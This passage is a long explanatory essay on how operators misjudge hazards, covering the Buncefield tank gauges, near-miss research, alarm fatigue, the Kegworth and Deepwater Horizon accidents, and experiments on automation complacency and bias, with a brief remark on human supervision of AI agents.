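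The previous arrangements were no better. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes Tank 912's original switch, from the early 1980s, as "non-checkable". By early April 2004 people at the site knew that the switch then on the tank was not working, but they kept using the tank for almost three months before the replacement arrived. A neighbouring petrol tank had run for at least nine months without a high-level switch.

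The gauge and the switch had separate technical faults, since a stuck gauge does not make a lever drop. But the same contractor looked after both, and the same poor fault reporting let both problems persist. The Competent Authority points out that the unreliable gauge increased dependence on the switch, which was often inoperable, and this in turn increased dependence on the gauge. Anyone who had treated the two failures as independent and multiplied their small probabilities would have badly underestimated the danger.

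A check that compared the level with the expected flow could have caught the stuck gauge, because the level in a filling tank should rise. The Competent Authority says later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm for such a mismatch. The Joint Research Centre says the installed system already had a discrepancy alarm, but staff had not set it up correctly for Tank 912. On either account, the tank had no working alarm of this kind that night. The supervisors could not easily make the comparison themselves, because they had no direct reading of the flow from that pipeline. They did not know that the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion.

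### Escapes by luck

Each time the gauge stuck and no petrol spilled, the people at Buncefield had some reason to feel the problem was manageable. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) calls this kind of event a "near miss", meaning a good outcome that depended on chance.

Two of the same researchers, Dillon and Tinsley, had already tested how people judge such escapes. In the first study in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to success, to a near miss in which luck prevented failure, or to failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed from those given after a failure.

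In a second set of experiments, participants planned the daily operations of a simulated vehicle and could consult estimates of damage to its wheels. The Dillon and Tinsley supplement shows that everyone received the same failure data, but one group also read a final paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option.

Participants who read the extra paragraph felt safer, but they had not necessarily lowered the probability of failure that they would state if asked. Past outcomes are evidence, so the paragraph might have given them a good reason to lower their estimate of the risk, but Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this did not account for the results. They speculate that the feeling comes from association and the stated probability from following rules. That would explain how an engineer can quote the correct failure rate and still act as if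 the danger had passed.

Bayes' rule can help estimate how much a run of safe outcomes should reassure an operator. Before the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, foam debris had struck the orbiter on at least seven launches, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. Suppose an engineer had thought it equally likely that such strikes destroyed one flight in ten or one in a hundred. Seven safe returns would have lowered the probability of the worse figure only from 50 to 34 per cent, because even at one loss in ten, seven flights in a row have a 48 per cent chance of returning safely. The safe landings also did not cancel the evidence from the strikes themselves that foam could hit the orbiter.

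Experience does not seem to protect people from the effect. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near miss. However, much of this research uses hypothetical scenarios, where a bad choice has little consequence for the participant. It is good evidence of the effect's direction but weak evidence of its size in a control room.

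How people interpret a near miss also matters. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people credit to good protection, from "vulnerable" ones, which they credit to luck. The same event can be either, depending on how it is described. A supervisor who frees a stuck gauge can report that the routine worked, or that the tank had no working level alarm until someone happened to look.

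### Alarms that people have learned to discount

Frequent false alarms create a different problem. If the detector from the valve repair is used where only one check in 1,000 involves a real leak, it will find 8 of the 10 leaks in 10,000 checks and give about 500 false alarms. Fewer than 2 alarms in 100 are genuine, so an operator who ignores them all will nearly always be right.

Making a detector more sensitive reduces the number of hazards it misses but usually produces more false alarms. Whether the plant becomes safer depends on how people respond. If a detector catches 80 per cent of leaks but operators act on only half the alarms, they act on 40 per cent of leaks. In a 2003 study cited in the review by Ahmadi Rad and colleagues, Bliss analysed alarm-related incidents in three American aviation databases and found that cautious design produces many false alarms, which can make pilots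 distrust the system.

The review also describes the 2009 collision of two metro trains in Washington, which killed nine people. A faulty track circuit had kept the automatic control system from detecting a stopped train. The system routinely generated so many track-circuit alarms that American investigators did not think the operators could have been expected to notice the important one and recognise the danger.

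Even correct alarms can lose their effect. British trains had a warning horn that made the same sound for a yellow signal, which tells the driver to be ready to stop, and for a red one. At Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999, a newly qualified driver passed several yellow signals in a row, cancelling the horn each time, and then did the same at a red. The resulting collision killed 31 people. Cancelling the horn had become a habit, and it sounded no different at the signal where he had to stop.

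Such accidents show that people can stop responding to alarms, but accident files rarely record the times an operator still took a repeated alarm seriously. Dillon-Merrill (2020), the Robin Dillon of the near-miss experiments, describes a study of hurricanes Bertha and Fran that looked for a "cry wolf" effect and did not find one. Both findings may be right, because a hurricane warning is rare and widely discussed, whereas a control-room alarm may sound dozens of times in a shift.

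### What the calculation is good for

Operators do not work out these probabilities during a shift, and the near-miss experiments suggest that people who have the statistics may act on a feeling instead. Bayes' rule therefore describes poorly how operators come to believe a hazard has gone. Its inputs are also often guesses. Nobody at Buncefield could have stated the switch's miss rate, because nobody there understood what the padlock was for.

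The people who design checks have more time, and rough numbers can be enough for their decisions. In the valve example, halving the detector's miss rate cuts the probability of a remaining leak from 17 to about 10 per cent, while eliminating its false alarms leaves it at 17. The crew would need three independent checks of this quality to bring the probability below 1 per cent, and no number of detectors with the same blind spot would achieve that. These comparisons hold for a fairly wide range of assumed repair failure rates, so a manager can use them without knowing the true rate.

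A computer could also do some of the arithmetic during operation. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 people, mainly chemical engineering students, handle alarms in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They used the plant's logs to build a Bayesian network, a model that applies Bayes' rule to many linked variables, to estimate an operator's chance of responding successfully, and found some measures that helped predict success. A tool that estimated whether a hazard remained would need other data, such as repair histories and test results.

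Operators can apply the central idea without numbers by asking how often the alarm would stay silent if the danger were still there. One supervisor at Buncefield had similar doubts about the gauge, which was becoming unreliable, and asked for a back-up high-level switch. The request was sensible, but a second switch of the same design, installed without its padlock, could have failed in the same way.

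## Keeping the belief when the evidence turns against it

Under Bayes' rule, a reading that is more likely if a hazard remains than if it is gone should make an operator less sure that the hazard is gone. Operators do not always respond this way. In 1990 Véronique De Keyser and David Woods, who studied how people run power plants and other fast-changing processes, used the term "fixation error" for a person's failure to revise an assessment of the situation when new evidence contradicts it.

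De Keyser and Woods (1990) described three forms of fixation error, in which people fail to revise their view of a situation despite evidence against it. Suppose a crew replaces a leaking seal on a pump, and the gas alarm beside it goes off again. In "everything but that", the crew blames the detector, then the wiring, then fumes from a paint shop, but never considers that the pump still leaks. In "this and nothing else", the crew is certain the seal is at fault and replaces it twice more while gas escapes from a crack in the casing. In "everything is OK", the crew hears the alarm and carries on because they believe they have fixed the leak.

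Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to judge it less strictly than evidence against it. It can cause a fixation error, but the error can also occur because the contrary reading never reaches the operator, or because the operator does not know enough to see that it is contrary.

Plan continuation means carrying on with the original plan after conditions have changed, often because of a deadline or the drawbacks of turning back. A crew can do this without holding a false belief. A pilot who knows that a thunderstorm has reached the airport, but lands anyway because the flight is late, has knowingly accepted a risk. In practice, plan continuation and false belief can reinforce each other. A crew that believes all is well sees no reason to change the plan, and pressure to finish gives it a motive to believe that.

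### Kegworth

On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing out of London for Belfast with 126 people on board when part of a fan blade broke off in its left engine. The crew shut down the right engine, which was undamaged. *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990) describes what Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch learned from the flight recorders, the wreckage and the two pilots, who survived.

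The broken blade disturbed the airflow through the left engine, which began to surge. The flow repeatedly broke down and recovered, and the engine thudded and shook the aircraft. A smell of burning reached the cockpit through the air conditioning, but no fire warning sounded. The commander took the controls and asked the first officer which engine was causing the trouble. "It's the le... it's the right one," the first officer replied. Nineteen seconds after the shuddering began, the commander told him to throttle back the right engine.

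Investigators could not establish why the first officer chose the right-hand engine, because he did not remember what he had seen on the instruments. He may have looked at them during a six-second lull between surges. The commander said he had suspected the right-hand engine because he thought the smoke was coming from the passenger cabin, and that engine supplied most of the cabin's air. That reasoning would have worked fairly well on other aircraft he had flown, but on this one the left-hand engine also supplied some of it. Trimble doubts that the commander had time to reason this way and thinks he more likely trusted the first officer.

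Throttling back the wrong engine did not make an accident inevitable. When the instruments are unclear, a pilot can reduce power on each engine in turn to find the one that is shaking. But the shuddering stopped within two seconds of the crew closing the right-hand throttle, which made the right-hand engine appear to be the faulty one.

The left engine stopped surging because of the autothrottle, a computer that moves the throttles to hold a chosen fan speed. During the surging, the engine's fan speed swung up and down and the autothrottle kept adjusting to it. The damaged engine could not sustain the power set for the climb. The crew disconnected the autothrottle just before closing the right throttle. By then it happened to have lowered the left throttle slightly, following a rule that protects an unresponsive engine from too much power. The left throttle stayed there, and the engine recovered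 and ran on at a fan speed 3 per cent below its previous level.

The pilots were unsure at first. The commander ordered the right engine shut down 43 seconds after the shuddering began, then held back, saying "Let's just see if it comes in." The first officer remarked that they still had smoke. Radio calls interrupted them, and they shut the engine down a little over two minutes after the first shudder. The smell then cleared from the cockpit, and the commander later said this finally convinced him. The smoke had probably come from blade tips rubbing against their seals in the left engine, and the worst of the rubbing was over once the surging stopped.

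The left engine was still badly out of balance. Its vibration indicator had reached the top of the scale within two seconds of the failure and stayed there for about three minutes, but neither pilot seems to have noticed. The pointer was a small lit marker close to a more prominent number of the same colour. The pilots had taken only a one-day course on this version of the aircraft, and no simulator with the new instruments was available. Earlier vibration indicators had also performed so badly that many pilots dismissed them. Once the crew had throttled back the right engine, they could no longer compare the damaged engine's readings with those of a healthy engine at climb power.

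About seven minutes after the first shudder, the commander started to review what had happened. "Now what indications did we actually get," he began, but a message from air traffic control interrupted him and he did not return to the question. By then the left engine was running slowly for the descent, and its vibration reading had fallen to just above normal.

Many passengers had seen flames or sparks from the left engine. When the commander announced that he had shut down the right one, some of them were puzzled, but none told the cabin crew. Three cabin attendants had also seen the fire, but they later said they had not heard him name the engine.

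As the aircraft levelled off on its way to East Midlands Airport, the commander increased power on the left engine, and it responded. The vibration rose to its maximum again, and neither pilot commented. Nearly four minutes later, 2.4 nautical miles from the runway, the engine lost power. The crew tried to restart the right engine, but in less than a minute the aircraft struck the ground beside the M1 and then hit the motorway's far embankment, killing 47 people.

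### Why the relief was convincing

Trimble thinks the accident would probably not have happened if the left engine had kept surging after the crew closed the right throttle. Besnard, Greathead and Baxter (2004) use the crash to describe a general weakness of mental models. An operator sees one event follow another as expected, concludes that the first caused the second, and becomes more confident in the model that predicted them. But the events may have had unrelated causes, in which case the prediction came true by chance.

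A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong such evidence can look. Suppose a pilot initially thinks either engine is equally likely to be at fault. If it is the right engine, the pilot expects closing its throttle to stop the shuddering nine times in ten. If it is the left, the pilot thinks there is only a one in fifty chance that the shuddering will stop by itself at that moment. Once the shuddering stops, Bayes' rule gives a 98 per cent probability that the right engine was at fault, so a pilot with these beliefs would be reasonable to find the evidence convincing.

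The figure of one in fifty is the weak point. A pilot who knew that disconnecting the autothrottle could calm a surging engine might put the chance at three in ten, which would change the probability to 75 per cent. The crew did not know about this effect, and Trimble recommends that pilots learn about it in training.

The vibration indicator matters even more. Suppose a maximum reading on the left engine is 18 times as likely if the left engine is damaged as if the right one is. For a pilot who knows nothing about the autothrottle effect, noticing the reading should cut the probability that the right engine is at fault from 98 to 71 per cent, which is far too uncertain to justify leaving that engine shut down. For a pilot who knows about the effect, the same reading should cut it from 75 to 14 per cent. A pilot who distrusts vibration indicators would revise less in either case.

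### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that Transocean operated for BP, were preparing to leave the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico so that another rig could later bring it into production. They had pumped cement into the bottom of the well to seal out oil and gas. The weight of the drilling mud in the well and the riser, the pipe connecting the seabed to the rig, also held the oil and gas back. Before leaving, the crew had to replace much of the mud with lighter seawater, and they would then rely on the cement to keep the oil and gas out.

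That morning they had raised the pressure inside the well, and it had held. This tested the casing and the seals near the top but not the cement at the bottom, because a plug lay above the cement. Testing the cement required a negative-pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside the well below the pressure outside.

For this test, the crew pumps seawater down the drill pipe to push the mud out of the upper part of the well. The crew then closes a rubber ring around the drill pipe, inside the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed. The ring isolates the well from the weight of the fluid in the riser above. The crew opens the drill pipe at the rig until the flow stops and the gauge reads zero, then closes it again and waits. If the cement is sound, the gauge stays at zero. If the pressure rises or the flow does not stop, something is entering the well.

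| Time | What the crew did | What the gauges showed, in pounds per square inch |
|---|---|---|
| 4:58 p.m. | Opened the drill pipe, then closed it | Drill pipe fell only to 260, then rose to 1,262 |
| About 5:26 | Tightened the rubber ring and tried again | Drill pipe fell to 0, then rose to 773 |
| Shortly before 6:00 | Released the pressure through a second line, the kill line | Drill pipe fell to 0, then rose to 1,400 over the next half-hour or so |
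| From about 7:15 | Opened the kill line and watched it for 30 minutes | Kill line stayed at 0, drill pipe stayed at 1,400 |

Each of the first three attempts was a failed test. Later analysis found that 1,400 pounds per square inch was roughly the pressure the oil and gas would have produced with no cement in the well. The disagreement between the two gauges in the last row was a second warning, because the drill pipe and the kill line both led to the same space below the rubber ring.

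The crew had an innocent explanation for the first failure. At about 5:10 they saw the fluid level in the riser dropping. The ring was not tight, and fluid was leaking past it into the well. They tightened the ring and topped up the riser, and the level held. The leak could have caused the odd readings up to that point, but it could not account for the pressure that returned afterwards.

Jason Anderson, who supervised the drilling crew, explained that pressure as a "bladder effect". He said the heavy fluid in the riser was pressing down on the rubber ring, which passed the pressure into the well below, and that this happened all the time. The driller apparently agreed. This account comes from three BP employees, and for two of them investigators had only notes from BP's own interviews. Transocean disputes the account, and neither Anderson nor the driller survived to give his own.

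The industry experts whom investigators consulted all said that no such effect exists. Even if it did, releasing the pressure from the drill pipe would have eliminated it, but the pressure had already come back three times. Don Vidrine, one of two BP well site leaders, was still uneasy and insisted on the new test through the kill line. When the gauge there stayed at zero, the group decided that the cement had passed.

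The zero reading should have counted against the bladder effect too. If fluid above the ring had been squeezing the well below it, the extra pressure would have appeared in both lines. Because only one line showed pressure, something was probably blocking the other. A likely candidate is the thick fluid that the crew had pumped in to separate the mud from the seawater. BP had made it from leftover material designed to plug cracks in rock. BP could discharge this material into the sea once it had passed through the well, instead of disposing of it on shore as hazardous waste. A closed valve or solidified gas could also have blocked the line, and the exact cause may never be known.

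At about eight o'clock the crew began replacing the remaining mud in the riser with seawater. This left the cement at the bottom as the only barrier against oil and gas entering the well, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout*. At 9:08 the crew stopped the pumps to check the returning fluid, and the pressure in the drill pipe rose when it should have been steady. At 9:30 the driller and Anderson noticed another unexplained difference in pressure between the drill pipe and the kill line. Gas reached the rig and exploded about 20 minutes later, killing eleven people.

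A week after the blowout, Bob Kaluza, the other well site leader, still described the test results as "rock solid". He also wrote to BP's managers suggesting they consider the bladder effect when working out how the blowout had happened.

### How a coincidence closes the question

In both accidents, people took a sensible step to find out what was wrong and got a reassuring result for a reason they did not know about. The pilots closed a throttle and the shuddering stopped. The rig crew moved the test to another line and the gauge stayed at zero. Both crews then treated the question as settled and turned to other work. The commander called his company's operations staff, the first officer spent two minutes trying to program the flight computer for the landing, and the rig crew went back to pumping.

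Both crews then interpreted later evidence through an explanation that already seemed complete. When the smoke cleared, the pilots could attribute it to the shutdown. When the left engine gave more power on demand, that seemed to confirm that they had kept the good one. The rig crew could not overlook the pressure in the drill pipe in the same way, because they were watching it on a gauge. They needed a reason for it, and the bladder effect let them treat a failed test as a reading that experienced people expected to see. That explanation was also vague enough to cover almost any pressure, so a higher reading would probably not have changed their minds.

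Acting on a doubt also becomes harder as time passes. On the rig, the crew could have opened the ring, pumped in more seawater to clear the thick fluid out of the well, and restarted the test, but that would have further delayed a job they thought they had finished. On the aircraft, restarting an engine was a much bigger step than leaving its throttle open would have been.

Reversing an action can expose a coincidence. If the pilots had opened the right throttle again and the shuddering had not returned, they would have had reason to doubt that the right engine had caused it. This check is risky when the engine might be on fire, as the first officer had told air traffic control it might be. A maintenance crew that has just declared a repair complete can usually repeat or reverse a step at much lower risk.

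### Whether the crews were biased

Investigators of the Macondo blowout thought that the people on the rig had started by assuming the cement was good, then kept running tests and proposing explanations until they had convinced themselves, a pattern known as confirmation bias. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker, whose work on hindsight Leveson draws on, and Woods, who helped define fixation error, are wary of stopping at that explanation. It is easy to call a crew biased in hindsight, when its belief is known to have been false. Dekker and Woods start instead from local rationality, the principle that what people do makes sense to them at the time, given what they know, what they are attending to and their goals.

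Trimble uses both kinds of explanation in the report on Kegworth. Trimble blames the original mistake on the pilots' haste, which went against their training and their operations manual, but is much more forgiving of their failure to question the diagnosis afterwards. According to the report, only an exceptional crew would have doubted the link between closing the throttle and the relief that followed, and Trimble found no sign that these pilots reacted to stress in an unusual way.

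The rig crew's situation also explains a good deal. Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for the negative-pressure test, and Transocean did not train its crews to interpret one. American regulations did not require the test at all. Nobody calculated beforehand what pressures to expect, and the written plan set no criterion for passing. Kaluza said they had not discussed what to do if the test failed. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2016) examines the blowout partly as a gap between "work as imagined" and "work as done". BP's engineering managers said afterwards they had thought the Transocean crew knew how to do the test, so brief instructions should have been enough.

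However, an investigator applying the principle of local rationality can make almost any decision look sensible by reconstructing enough of the person's circumstances. A decision may follow reasonably from a belief the person had poor grounds for holding, and applying the principle does not establish how good those grounds were.

Cases in which people noticed the contrary evidence are more revealing. The Kegworth pilots do not seem to have registered the vibration reading, so their later error looks more like a problem of attention, display design and training than of biased reasoning. On the rig, the men saw the 1,400 psi reading and talked about it. Vidrine told BP's interviewers that he kept returning to it for so long that the crew found it funny.

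The crew also held the two gauges to different standards. The readings conflicted, so at least one of them was misleading. The crew looked for a harmless explanation for the worrying reading, but there is no sign that anyone questioned the reassuring one. Confirmation bias would produce this pattern, which makes the case for bias more convincing here than at Kegworth. The lack of training helps explain why experienced people accepted such a poor explanation.

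A crew that keeps its belief after one bad reading may be reasoning correctly, because under Bayes' rule strong earlier evidence can outweigh that reading. To investigate further, researchers could ask crews in a simulator to state in advance how confident they are and which readings would mean failure. If a crew then saw one of those readings and still judged the test passed, it could not be because they didn't know what the reading meant. Eye-tracking could show whether they had looked at the gauge. Researchers could also stop the exercise halfway and show the same readings to equally trained people who had taken no part. If most of these newcomers also accepted the result, the readings and the training would be enough to explain the error. If most rejected it, the crew's commitment to its own diagnosis would be the better explanation.

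Macondo offers only imperfect versions of that comparison. Lee Lambert, a trainee well site leader, asked about the bladder effect and accepted the answer. He later agreed that it did not make sense, but by then he knew the well had blown out. Mark Hafle, a BP engineer in Houston, spoke to Vidrine by phone shortly before nine o'clock, with data from the rig on his screen. He had not been part of the discussion on the rig, so he could have looked at the pressures afresh. But Vidrine told him that there had been problems with the test and they had resolved them, so Hafle heard the conclusion before he had any reason to examine the readings.

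## Relying on automation as the safeguard

The crew on the Deepwater Horizon saw the troubling pressure reading and explained it away. Operators of highly reliable automation may never see such a reading, because they rely on the automation to monitor the readings. If a gas-monitoring program has reported every leak for five years, its operators have good reason to spend their time on other work. If it then misses a leak, they will still believe the air is clear, although nobody has checked.

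Designers, by contrast, often count on a person to catch what the automation misses. The plant is then meant to have two safeguards, but it may have only one because the person has stopped looking.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate a process partly because they think people are slow and unreliable, but they leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

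Taking over from automation becomes harder as the automation improves. Operators who rarely control a plant by hand lose the skill, and they know less about what the plant has been doing. Yet they usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

Bainbridge cites laboratory research in which even motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. An alarm could do the monitoring, but then someone has to make sure the alarm works. If a company installs a computer because it can weigh more variables, more quickly, than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge ends with the irony that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, may require the most spending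 on operator training.

Her paper draws on industrial experience and earlier psychology. It gives strong reasons to expect poor supervision but does not measure how poor it is or when it occurs. Experimenters studied those questions in the following decades.

### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency is the behaviour of monitoring an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from flight crews and others, instead describes complacency as a state of mind, a self-satisfaction that can reduce vigilance because of an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state".

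Automation bias means relying on an automated aid's output, or on its lack of warnings, instead of checking other available information. It can lead to errors of omission and errors of commission. Suppose a program monitors a gas pipe and advises the maintenance crew. The crew make an error of omission if the program fails to report a leak and they miss it too, even though a gauge on the same panel shows the pressure falling. They make an error of commission if the program wrongly reports that the line is clear and recommends opening it, and they open it without checking the gauge or despite its reading.

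Complacency and bias overlap, but one can occur without the other. An operator who has stopped looking at the gauge is complacent even on days when the program makes no mistakes. An operator who checks the gauge carefully, sees that it contradicts the program, and sides with the program anyway is biased but not complacent. An operator who follows a faulty program and has no other source of information shows neither.

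### A monitor that never varies

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The study measured how well participants caught the malfunctions that the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

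After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people using one with variable reliability. Some of the constant routines had low reliability, which suggests that consistency can encourage complacency even when reliability is not especially high.

When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently for half an hour, however reliable the automated routine was. This complicates Bainbridge's argument about vigilance, because competition for their attention seems to have mattered more than boredom. The experiment does not show that they could have monitored as well through an eight-hour shift in which nothing failed.

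Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention, affects both novices and experts, and does not go away with simple practice. In a 2005 study, experienced air traffic controllers used a device that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the device missed a conflict, considerably fewer controllers noticed it than when they were working without the device.

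Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found commission errors in a simulator study with pilots. Every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would only reduce an engine's power to idle after such an alert, not shut it down.

### The same events with and without an aid

People miss things without automation too, so an experiment needs a comparison group without the aid to show that the aid causes errors of omission. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick included such a group in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka's final report to NASA on several years of this research, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

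Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. These events happened 100 times in all. Half the students had an aid that announced the events and told them what to do. These students knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges and map were always right.

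The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others.

| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 right | 71.9 right |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.4 missed | 0.2 missed |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 3.9 instructions followed | No instruction to follow |
| All 100 | 88.7 right | 83.7 right |

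Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, and those without it missed 3 per cent. Skitka elsewhere gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65 per cent, which would mean they missed 35 per cent. That may be an error, because the group's total score is consistent only with the figure in the table, and 65 per cent is also the share of wrong instructions they followed.

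The result shows that a designer who treats a person and an aid as independent safeguards can underestimate how many events will get past both. The aid failed to announce 6 events in 100, and students working without it missed 3 per cent of those events. If the two safeguards were independent, about 2 events in 1,000 would get past both. The actual figure was about 24 in 1,000, nearly 14 times as many, because having the aid made students worse at catching the events it failed to announce.

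Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap as cause for alarm about cockpit design. But the aided students did better overall, getting about 11 more of the ordinary events right and losing about 6 through missed events and wrong instructions. The aid is worth having if all errors are equally serious, but it does more harm than good if the errors it causes are more than about 1.8 times as serious as the errors it prevents. In a plant where the aid prevents slow responses to routine alarms but occasionally hides a gas leak, the ratio could easily be higher than that.

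The aid announced 94 per cent of events, but on average the students thought it had announced only 81 per cent. Overestimating the aid therefore does not explain why they relied on it. Students who said the aid let them hand over responsibility, or that it made them more accurate, made more omission errors (correlations of about 0.4) and more commission errors (about 0.6). People can therefore rely on an aid they consider mediocre, and a questionnaire about how reliable they think it is may do little to predict their mistakes.

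In another experiment, Skitka had 144 students work alone or in pairs, and the pairs did no better than the individuals. On average, the students missed 1.85 of six unannounced events. If two partners had missed events independently at that rate, only about 0.6 of the six would have been missed by both. But partners watched the same display with the same aid, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve. Skitka suggests that people may put in less effort when they share responsibility, although the experiment did not test this.

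Adding the word "verify" to each instruction had no effect, and telling students that they must check the instructions did not reliably reduce errors. Explaining beforehand that they might follow wrong instructions or overlook events the aid missed reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but did not reduce omissions. Students who know they may be misled can check the gauge whenever an instruction appears, but they get no such cue when the aid misses an event.

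### How much people verify

Error counts don't show how people came to make the errors. To measure checking directly, J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey (2008) had twenty-four participants run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The experimenters recorded which information participants looked up to verify each diagnosis, then made the aid give a false one.

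Participants checked less than they needed to, and those who accepted the false diagnosis tended to have checked the least. Some people who checked too little still avoided the error. Participants who had experienced failures of the aid in training checked more than the others.

One experiment suggests that people who have seen an automated aid fail distrust only the function that failed. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, the aid failed to raise alarms for some participants, while others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the missed alarms watched for them more carefully and made fewer errors of omission, but they did not check the aid's diagnoses more carefully or make fewer errors of commission.

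An operator who has learned to watch for leaks that the monitoring program misses may still accept its message that a repaired line is clear. But both samples were small, and the experiments cannot show how long such caution lasts once people are back at work.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle

If complacency is a problem of attention, a system that keeps people focused on the task should prevent it. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues tested this idea with 106 drivers on a track. Each driver supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag in their path.

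Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) still hit the obstacle while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility did not prevent these crashes either.

Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers supervising a car must watch the road and also understand the need to act. Some drivers understood what was happening on the road but apparently expected, wrongly, that the car would deal with the obstacle. A camera that tracks where drivers look would have rated them as attentive.

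The sample is large enough to show that this was not peculiar to one or two people, although the true rate among similar drivers could plausibly be between about 19 and 39 per cent. Half an hour of faultless driving on a closed track may also have led drivers to trust the car more than they would in traffic, but owners of such cars may experience months of faultless driving.

### What changes as automation does more

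Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry one out. In a hospital, it might flag an abnormal symptom, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run a drug pump. Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated, then calculated how closely performance followed that ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1.

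More automation was associated with better performance while the system worked (average correlation 0.51), but with worse performance when the automation failed and people had to do the job by hand (average −0.34). It was also associated with lower awareness of the situation (average −0.29). The harm seemed most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. A program that displays the pressure history of a pipe may therefore leave its operators better prepared for a failure than one that signals when to open the pipe.

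Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance when the automation broke down. In five of them, more automation went with worse performance. Two found no relationship, and the other two found a weak one in the opposite direction.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a complex plant. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should derive design principles from studying complex settings. This is a good reason not to apply the average correlations to a refinery. But a real plant changes in many ways when its owner automates it, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the automation in a field study. Laboratory experiments are still useful for showing that such an effect can occur.

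### AI aids and agents

Experiments with AI aids in medicine show similar commission errors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists of varying experience an aid for reading mammograms. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced accuracy at every level of experience, and the less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the aid.

The evidence on partly automated cars has been less consistent, so Vasta and Biondi (2025) set out to combine it in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Some earlier studies had found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, and others that workload was about the same as in manual driving. Some had also recorded a marked increase in glances away from the road.

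No participant in these experiments supervised an AI agent, a program that plans a task, carries it out and reports the result. Supervising one is much like the laboratory tasks, because the supervisor usually has other work and a run of good results gives little reason to check. Checking may take more work, since confirming that an agent has fixed a fault can mean repeating much of its investigation. But the supervisor may have more time than a pilot or driver and can ask for logs or test results. Given the older experiments, it is reasonable to expect complacency here, but they cannot establish how common it is.

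### The dispute over complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers had not shown complacency. Nobody can look at every display at once, so even someone who monitors perfectly will miss some events. A missed failure therefore does not prove that someone monitored too little. To prove that, a researcher must establish how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

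The argument is easier to follow with a simple rule. A look is worth making when

$$q\,L > c$$

where q is the chance that it reveals a problem the operator would otherwise miss, L is the loss it would prevent, and c is the cost of taking attention from other work. Better automation lowers q, so a sensible operator should look less often.

In Skitka's simulation, an automated aid made each look at the gauges much less likely to reveal something new. A gauge stayed in the red for ten seconds, so a student had to look about 400 times in the 67 minutes of flying to be sure of catching every gauge event. There were 78 events, so without the aid about one look in five would find something. The aid announced all but four, so with it only about one look in 100 would find something new. Whether so many looks were worthwhile depends on how much a missed event matters compared with a lapse in steering,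 which the experiment did not specify. Missing 41 per cent of unannounced events might have been careless or a reasonable way to divide attention.

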